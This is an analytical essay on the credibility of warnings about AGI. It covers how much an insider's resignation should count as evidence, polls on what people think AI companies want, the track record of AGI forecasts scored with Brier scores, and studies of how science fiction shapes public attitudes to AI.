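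The resignation of an employee chosen in advance would be much stronger evidence, because few people give up a lucrative job over a danger that isn't there. But the public heard about Coxon because he resigned. If each of a company's 3,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of leaving in alarm over nothing, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. News that somebody has resigned should then have almost no effect on the public's estimate of the danger. Nolan notes that such resignations are not uncommon in the industry.

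The number of people who resign is more informative. On these figures, a listener should expect about 12 alarmed resignations if the danger is serious and about 3 if it isn't, so a single one would be reassuring. But people influence each other, and one viral post may prompt several resignations, so a dozen in the same week would be weaker evidence than a dozen over several years.

The replies from Hubinger and Marks need the same care. A listener can justifiably multiply the odds again for each colleague who agrees only if their judgments are independent, and these people share an employer and much of their evidence. They also gave up less by agreeing than Coxon did by leaving. Their agreement is good evidence that fear is widespread inside Anthropic, which outsiders might otherwise have doubted, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified.

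### What people think the companies want

No pollster appears to have asked the public directly whether the warnings about AI are hype. The closest polls are about AI companies' motives in general.

CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults in May why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine and to make people's tasks easier. Many respondents must have chosen both selfish and generous motives, so the public seems to accept that a company with something to gain can also have other motives.

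Other polls also suggest suspicion, along with a good deal of uncertainty. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), 5% of respondents said the people leading AI development represent their interests and 37% said they don't, but 54% said they didn't know enough to say. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI. YouGov (2026) found that 54% thought companies were investing too much in AI, though people might say so because they think AI is overrated or because they think it is dangerous.

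None of this shows how people interpret a warning. Someone who thinks Anthropic wants power could take Hubinger's 10% as a confession or as an advertisement. After the resignation, large majorities told pollsters they were concerned about human survival, so probably only a minority dismiss the danger as a sales trick. A pollster could measure how common that view is by showing random groups the same warning from a chief executive, an employee or someone who had just resigned, and asking each group why the speaker gave it.

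*The hype effect* tested hype experimentally by showing 622 Americans one of ten video segments about AI in finance or self-driving cars, with neutral, mildly exaggerated or strongly exaggerated wording. The exaggeration had little direct effect on how credible people found the scientists, but people who felt more anxious afterwards rated scientists, journalists and news sources as less credible. The researchers didn't assign the anxiety at random, so anxious people may simply be less trusting. If fear does reduce trust, a warning about extinction could harm the speaker's credibility even when the audience takes the danger seriously. A single video also can't show whether years of exaggeration reduce trust, even among people who recognise it, as Intemann fears.

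### When the product disappoints

For most people, the most direct evidence about AI is the product on their own phone or computer. In YouGov's February 2026 poll, 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Axios describes a hypothetical typical manager who uses it as a search engine and to write better emails, and who finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive. A warning that AI might end civilization will sound ridiculous to such a person if they have just watched a chatbot make up a restaurant.

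The manager is reasonable to treat a company's products as some evidence of what its technology can do, but they are a poor guide to its best systems. People who try AI now and then may be using a cheap or old model, while employees of the leading companies work with models that nobody else has seen. Performance is also uneven: OpenAI's Astra can work alone for hours but often fails, so a user who gives it one routine job may see only the failure. Unreliability matters much less for some dangers than for office work, since a hacking program that succeeds one time in ten can keep trying.

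The companies have made the problem worse by telling the public several stories at once. Their commercials are about small conveniences, their executives talk about curing cancer, and some of their researchers talk about extinction. Axios notes that people who hear that today's AI will transform their lives compare the claim with their own experience and wonder why others are so excited. If they hear instead that tomorrow's AI could be far more powerful and possibly catastrophic, they ask why anyone is racing to build it. YouGov concludes from its interviews with Americans that they want AI to earn their trust "through proof rather than hype". Companies can prove a promise by releasing a product that works. People who warn of extinction have to rely on smaller incidents, arguments and their own credibility, because only the event itself would be complete proof.

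## The record of past predictions

People who can't evaluate a claim about AGI themselves can look at how its proponents' past predictions turned out. Proponents have been predicting dates for AGI since the 1950s, and most of the early dates passed without anyone building it. In the past two years, however, forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

### How to score a forecaster

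A track record compares someone's past predictions with what happened. The simplest measure is accuracy, or how close the predictions came. Calibration measures how well a forecaster's confidence matches the results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecast must also be precise enough to turn out wrong. Nobody can grade "machines will one day transform society", and Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* concludes that many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge.

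The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration in one number. For yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters consider the same ten things AI might do within a year. The bold one gives each a 90% chance, and the cautious one gives each 60%.

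| Events that happen | Bold forecaster's score | Cautious forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Each event that fails to happen adds a penalty of 0.81 for the bold forecaster and 0.36 for the cautious one, before averaging. If only six events happen, the bold forecaster does worse than someone who answered 50% every time. The bold forecaster beats the cautious one only if at least eight happen.

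Hardly any famous predictions of AGI included a probability, and without one, nobody can calculate a Brier score. Critics can only call such a prediction true or false, which treats a speaker who meant "probably" the same as one who meant "certainly".

### The predictions that gave AGI a bad name

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The *New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. The newspaper also ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The actual machine was a room-size grid of 400 light sensors that sorted images.

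Rosenblatt (1958) himself told readers of his laboratory's magazine that they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control", so reporters were not solely to blame for the exaggeration. His claim was more modest than the prediction of a machine that reproduces itself, but it still went far beyond what the perceptron could do. According to the *Times*, the Navy expected to take about a year to finish the first perceptron able to read and write. Modern neural networks, which descend from the perceptron, can talk, see and write, so part of the Navy's forecast came true some sixty years later.

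Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, dates this prediction to 1965, when it appeared in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many such quotations for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960, which would make Simon's deadline 1980.

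Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with people face to face. This is only a partial defence, because a worker can have a comparative advantage at something a machine does better, as long as the machine is better still at other things. The qualification therefore limits Simon's claim about employment but not his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

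The most quoted prediction may never have been made. In *Life* magazine, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said that his team had never demonstrated the robot to Darrach, although Darrach describes watching it push a block off a platform. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

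Minsky's denial is weak evidence because the quotation embarrassed him, but Raphael's account and the other errors make the quotation unreliable. The archive lists it without mentioning the dispute. Minsky's published work provides better evidence against him. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". According to Darrach, Minsky's colleagues thought the shorter timetable in the disputed quotation was wishful, and often said "give us 15 years". If Darrach reported this accurately, their estimate was also wrong.

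Some forecasters moved their predicted date later as it approached. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken German codes in the Second World War, was among the first to argue that an intelligent machine would design better ones in an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 his guess for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years. He had moved the date sixteen years later over eight years, though revising a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes.

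Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has made so many forecasts with specific dates that others can grade them in bulk. He graded his own predictions for 2009 and called 86% of them correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, graded them independently and judged a little over 40% true or mostly true. In a similar exercise for his 2019 predictions, volunteers judged about a quarter true or mostly true and about two thirds false. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes a book by Kurzweil among its five case studies.

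A quarter is a poor score, but many of the predictions were specific claims about gadgets twenty years ahead, and random guesses would be unlikely to have done as well. Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, still has three years left. In the test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on his forecast that requires much longer conversations.

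### Always twenty years away

Quotations like these are a biased sample because people repeat the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to be systematic in *How We’re Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

They tested two popular jokes about such dates. One is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. This was false, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of it. The other is that AI is always about twenty years away, near enough to seem important but far enough that the forecaster will have retired. This had some truth, since 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions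 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

Experts' and non-experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive had almost the same distribution, and both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed. Experts also contradicted each other, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise in AI adds little to such forecasts. They thought this was mainly because forecasters lack feedback. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, but someone who predicted AGI in 1990 might never have learned how accurate the prediction was.

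The disagreement among the predicted dates is good evidence that most of them were wrong, since contradictory dates can't all be right. It doesn't show that all of them were too early. Someone who said in 2012 that artificial general intelligence was twenty years away was predicting 2032, which many forecasters now think is too late.

People who publish predictions may also differ from their colleagues. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people questioned by a single interviewer. Donald Michie's 1972 survey gives a different picture of the early experts. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that 17 respondents expected adult-level AI within 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 thought it would take more than 50 years.

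*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) noted that almost three quarters of those answers had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year predictions expired in 2022, so that share is now about 41%. Even so, the typical expert in 1972 was far more careful than the people whose remarks made the field notorious.

### Eighteen months of low guesses

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with the results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

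Todd himself joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, and his forecasts were higher than most. The table shows some of the misses.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on a hard programming test by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
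| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year when AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached that score more than three years early. Forecasters in 2022 had also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. According to Gizmodo, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI won gold in July 2025.

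Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he expected the pace to fall partly back to normal. He also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, forecasters should expect a score that has risen from 2% to 4% to double again, to 8%, but intuitively they add another two points and expect 6%.

Todd has a stake in this assessment, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The misses are also less independent than they look, because faster progress in AI than expected would make forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. Several errors in the same direction may therefore amount to one error about the pace of progress. None of these questions was about AGI itself. Cautious forecasts did well on the economy, where most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment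 or economic output by now.

The pattern was also weaker in 2025 than in 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the respondents expected a score of 88% on a test of repairing software, but the best model reached 81%. The respondents underestimated revenue by about half. One respondent, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, also guessed somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

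Older evidence on forecasting AI is also mixed. Open Philanthropy describes an analysis of 152 questions about AI on the site Metaculus, where the forecasts were better than chance but worse than the site's average for other subjects. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is hard to judge because the forecasts came without probabilities, and a writer who predicted only safe things could get every one right.

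### Missed deadlines and a disappointing launch

Some company leaders fare worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction of the Olympiad medal was a hit. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

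The ledger's results and Todd's are compatible because they use different standards. A forecast that comes true eight months late is a miss in the ledger, but Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The better standard depends on the listener's decision. A year's delay matters to an investor who borrowed money because of the predicted date, but not to a worker choosing a career. Todd's rule is also based on short-term forecasts. If leaders' longer forecasts also take up to three times as long as stated, "AGI in five years" could mean fifteen.

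Amodei's larger prediction, that AI would surpass almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, has a year left. Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably" arrive before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. Musk was more certain, saying that AI would "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, after more than two years of anticipation. Altman said using it was like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Users soon posted examples of its mistakes. On the first day, a fault in the system that chose which version of the model would answer made GPT-5 seem less capable. Many people also missed the friendlier model it had replaced, and OpenAI brought that model back for paying customers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and commentators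 asked whether AI had stopped improving.

AI progress had not stalled with GPT-5. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete on its own, found that the model was roughly on the existing trend. GPT-5 disappointed users partly because OpenAI had released several other models since GPT-4, so they compared it with a model a few months old instead of one from 2023. Thirteen months after the launch, OpenAI had an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. Altman had promoted GPT-5 badly, and for several months people cited its launch as evidence about whether AGI was near, although it was almost worthless for that purpose.

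### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a better test. It describes month by month how AI might come to automate AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027, and it includes figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power so that readers could check it. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. These claims are compatible because a forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put more than half the probability on the years after it.

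In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, graded its first year. They estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised the estimate to 75% when more data came in. The scenario predicted that the best score on the software test would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions accurate, including that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

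At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. That is a modest delay for a scenario that many people had considered science fiction. But the writers graded their own predictions, and even if the early, ordinary events happen on schedule, that is weak evidence that the later, extraordinary ones will happen.

They have kept revising their own forecasts. At the time of the grading, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that fully automates coding was 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 because programming agents were improving faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the original method.

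In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

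Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, such an acceleration had less than a 4% chance. They say that their model was wrong. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but a forecaster this surprised should trust the next version of the model less, including its 2027 forecast. METR's figure is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the usual rate.

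A careful forecaster should publish revisions in both directions. But an outsider who remembers only the headlines may see someone who said 2027, backed away, and then said 2027 again.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind.

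### Grading the sceptics

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later the program Mac Hack beat him. He answered that he had only been describing the programs of the time. Muehlhauser still considers Dreyfus the most substantive critic of early AI. Dreyfus was right on the main question, which was whether Simon's timetable was realistic.

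Recent sceptics have made similar mistakes. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, even if it was "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions like this. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that followed, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

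The Brier score allows a rough comparison between Marcus and the proponents. If "pure fantasy" means a 5% chance, Marcus's penalty is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. If that means a 95% chance, his penalty is (0.95 − 0)², also about 0.90. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, and his penalty is 0.86, slightly less than Marcus's.

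Sceptics have an advantage, though, because they rarely name dates. When Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", he gave no measurement that could show whether he was right. Someone who had predicted every January since 1956 that AGI would not arrive that year would have an excellent Brier score, but repeating that prediction would give people no warning in the year AGI did arrive.

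The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions collects predictions that AI would advance sooner than it did, and its web address contains the phrase "boys who cried AI". No website seems to put as much effort into collecting the opposite error. Many of the archive's entries are fair, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's guess in 2001 that a self-improving AI would take off around 2008 or 2010, but others are not. Mark Zuckerberg's entry is a statement of Meta's goals, and the archive gave Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, a deadline of 2021 for a remark about "the near future". Because the site leaves out successful predictions, it can't show how often anyone was right.

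### Do audiences keep score?

Pollsters rarely, if ever, ask people what they know about earlier AI forecasts. The research on how audiences respond to failed predictions comes from studies of courtrooms, politics and weather forecasting, so applying it to AGI takes some guesswork.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people read testimony from witnesses who were either confident or hesitant. At first, people found the confident witnesses more credible. When a detail turned out to be false, a witness who had been sure of it lost more credibility than one who had expressed doubt, and could end up the less credible of the two. People seemed to be judging calibration, or whether a witness's confidence was a reliable guide to accuracy. Later experiments by Tenney and other colleagues (2019) found that this penalty applied to people who had stated their confidence in words. Those who had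 only looked and sounded confident mostly kept their advantage.

Hinton should therefore have lost more credibility by saying "completely obvious" than he would have by saying "quite likely." But participants in these experiments learned within minutes who had been wrong. Someone who hears a confident prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 has to wait years to find out whether it was right. During that time the speaker keeps the credibility gained by sounding confident, and the listener may forget who made the prediction.

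Philip Tetlock tracked the predictions of 284 political experts for about two decades and found, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), that the famous ones tended to be less accurate. Journalists prefer guests who have one big idea and no doubts, and such people were poor forecasters. If the same is true of AGI, the public hears mostly from the less accurate forecasters on both sides.

Todd's results do not fit this pattern, since the famous company leaders did better than superforecasters, the group Tetlock's later research made known. One explanation is that company leaders see unreleased models and know how much computing power they have bought. Another is that people who always predict rapid progress seem right whenever it happens. The second explanation would also account for the 1960s, when insiders with the same advantages were badly wrong. Eighteen months is too short to distinguish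 between the two explanations.

False alarms are the closest comparison for warnings about AI. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%. This suggests people stop taking shelter after too many false alarms.

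Other studies found little sign that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where most tornado warnings are false alarms. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and the actual rate of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they said they would take shelter. After two hurricanes in 1996, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an unnecessary evacuation order for the first had little effect on people's decisions about the second.

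So a few false alarms may do less damage than forecasters fear, at least when people think the source is competent and the precaution is easy. Warnings about AGI differ in both respects. Sheltering in a basement from a tornado takes half an hour, while halting AI development would cost a great deal. On the other hand, one agency issues tornado warnings several times a year, while few people alive today heard Simon's or Good's failed predictions firsthand. Warnings of extinction often have no date, so they can't become false alarms in the ordinary sense, although listeners may still tire of them.

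### Why failures stick

Simon's prediction about chess came true in 1997, thirty years late. The champion's defeat made headlines, but people soon decided that chess didn't require real intelligence. Computer scientists have long complained that people define AI as whatever machines can't do yet. Successes also tend to come gradually. Machine translation didn't become good on any particular day, so people have no occasion to remember who predicted it. Failed forecasts are easier to remember because they have a named author, a quotation and a deadline that passed.

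Paul Slovic (1993) asked students how much various events at a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Events that damaged trust had much stronger effects than events that built it. If people judge forecasters in the same way, several accurate predictions may not make up for one ridiculous one.

In hindsight, people give successful predictions less credit. *AI prediction case study 1*, on the 1956 conference that founded the field, warns that people tend to think past events were inevitable and that everyone should have seen them coming. In 2024 the median researcher thought AI was thirty years from solving a problem like Navier–Stokes. Now that it has done so, the achievement may seem an obvious next step, and the few who predicted it get little credit. The same bias makes Simon look more foolish than he was, since in 1960 nobody knew how hard AI would be.

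People often hold one person's failed prediction against others who had no part in it. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative website Townhall, Bolt (2026) used Hinton's mistake about radiologists to criticize "AI doomerism" in general. The mistake is a good reason to be wary when Hinton calls something obvious, but little reason to dismiss Yudkowsky, who argues from different premises. It also has little bearing on whether AI could cause extinction, since a prediction about hospital staffing can fail for reasons such as regulation or growing demand for scans.

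Psychologists have found that people generalize most readily about groups they don't belong to. George Quattrone and Edward Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a student making a choice, and asked how many others at that student's university would make the same one. Participants were more inclined to assume that others would do the same when the student came from the rival university. To most people AI researchers are a distant group, and the phrase "experts predict AGI" makes it sound as if they all agree.

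Generalizing from one forecaster's failure to another's forecast is sometimes justified, because forecasters who share a method tend to share its errors. If several people extrapolate the same trend and it changes, all of them will be wrong. But Simon's optimism came from programs that followed hand-written rules, while Kokotajlo's comes from measurements of trained neural networks, so Simon's failure is weak evidence that Kokotajlo is wrong. It is still reasonable to discount both men's forecasts somewhat because of their enthusiasm for their own field.

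People can generalize from successes too. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes attending a conference in 2015 as a journalist and publishing an article that called all the talk of AI risk there a distraction from helping the poor. He now considers that a serious mistake and trusts the whole community that took AI seriously at the time "much, much more". Matthews works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he is not a neutral observer. He admits that trusting the group is "a blunt heuristic", given how much its members disagree. The group also includes Yudkowsky, who wrongly expected the takeoff by 2010.

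## The association with science fiction

Films about murderous computers appeared decades before anyone could build a computer that held a conversation. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew. In *The Terminator* (1984), the military AI Skynet tries to exterminate humanity, and in *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in a simulated world. People who warn about AGI today are describing something that much of their audience has already seen in films.

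Science fiction films shape how people picture AI and expect it to behave, and may make them more or less afraid of it. They also let doubters dismiss a warning as "science fiction", which seems to refute it without any argument. Most researchers have studied the effect on fear. The dismissal matters more for the credibility of AGI proponents, but hardly anyone has tested how well it works.

### Where the images come from

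People tend to judge an unfamiliar risk by whatever examples come to mind most easily. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that people turn to films because history has few examples of a new technology nearly ending the world. Experts also draw on films. Ian Hogarth, a co-author of the State of AI Report, referred to *Jurassic Park* in a newspaper essay warning about "God-like AI".

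*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers".

Films come up much more often when people have to imagine the future. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying technical subjects. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Seven of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them still mentioned it.

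The interviewers asked the students to describe a very good and a very bad future with AI, whether or not they expected either. The bad futures were vivid and had plots, such as a civil war between humans and robots. The good ones were mostly vague, or consisted of robots doing the cooking and cleaning. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

Few of the students expected the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic and six thought it was entirely unrealistic, while most of the others saw some truth in it but thought it greatly exaggerated. They typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away, though the interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged distant dates. If people think of machine takeover as a problem for a later century, they may find a warning about 2030 hard to take seriously even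 though they can picture the event in detail.

Fiction probably has most influence when people know little else about a technology. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) drew on 20 focus groups in Britain about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Nanotechnology was the least familiar, and fiction was often the first, and sometimes the only, thing participants could recall about it. AI is no longer so unfamiliar. Half of the Budapest interviews took place in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, and the students interviewed later relied less on films and more on their own use of ChatGPT. Some thought that using it had exposed the films' exaggerations, while others thought it made the films look more realistic.

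An experiment suggests that a single film can change how people picture a technology. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief makes friends with his household robot. Another 27 watched a film without robots. Afterwards the first group reported a clearer idea of how such robots could help old people, by a point on a five-point scale, and the difference remained two weeks later.

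The film did not make students significantly more willing to use such a robot. The average difference was 0.16 points, well within what chance would produce. Appel and colleagues still conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance, because students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel closer to them, and those who felt closer were more willing to use one. But the researchers assigned only the film at random. The other links are correlations, and students who already liked robots might have scored high on all these measures. The experiment was also small enough to miss a real effect, and its robot was friendly.

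### Whether films make people afraid

ICDS (2018), a defence think tank in Estonia, quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre as wondering whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of scaremongering.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they explain on the website Good Authority. They varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Before giving their views on the weapons, half of the sample said which science fiction films and series they had seen, so that these would be fresh in their minds. The other half answered the film questions afterwards.

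Neither the phrase "killer robots" nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter assigned the order of the questions, so the reminder may well have caused this extra opposition. However, it appeared only among the keenest viewers, who were a small group, so it is more likely to be a fluke than a result found across the whole sample. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the phrase did not increase opposition, and concluded that campaigners were channelling an existing fear.

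*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used pictures from films instead of titles, in an experiment that was part of the March 2020 survey. Everyone read a definition of AI. Respondents were then randomly assigned to read that AI could improve lives, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements or neither. Each person also saw either no picture or one of three kinds: Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, friendly robots, or the film villains Skynet and Ultron, which made 16 groups in all. Respondents then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

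The pictures made a significant difference only in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was highest (2.70) when the hopeful statement came with the virtual assistants, and lowest (2.22) when the alarming one came with the villains, Skynet and Ultron. Overall, support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful statement and 2.41 after the alarming one. These two figures differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no statement.

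With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest of 16 averages by about 0.3 points, so the gap of half a point is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the combined effect of text and pictures was statistically significant, and the highest and lowest groups were the ones you would expect. A picture of the Terminator may therefore make an alarming article slightly more alarming.

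Watching films for years could affect people's opinions more than seeing one picture. To look for such an effect, Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support for AI in March nor any change in it by the autumn. Frequent viewers became somewhat more favourable to AI if they also followed technology news, most of which was positive at the time, and less favourable if they often talked about technology. But all the combinations of this kind that the researchers tested explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later support.

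Films therefore seem to have at most a small effect on how much people support or oppose AI. The American evidence predates ChatGPT, and the questions were about weapons or AI in general. None of these experiments measured whether people think AGI is possible or find its proponents believable.

### Why viewing habits prove little

Other surveys have found that fans of science fiction are friendlier to new technology than most people. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) surveyed 287 people about which of 12 robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more of the films thought better of robots, although half portrayed robots negatively. The correlation was 0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

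Frequent viewers are also more open to technologies that exist only in fiction. In February 2024 researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing both. Those who felt more immersed in it were more likely to believe that both would happen. Most research on science fiction measures support or fear rather than plausibility.

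These correlations do not show that films change anyone's mind. Someone who loves gadgets probably watches more science fiction and also thinks better of robots, as Riek and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly half of their respondents were at a London screening of *Blade Runner* and were about to enter a room with a real robot. Expecting a technology may also lead people to look for stories about it.

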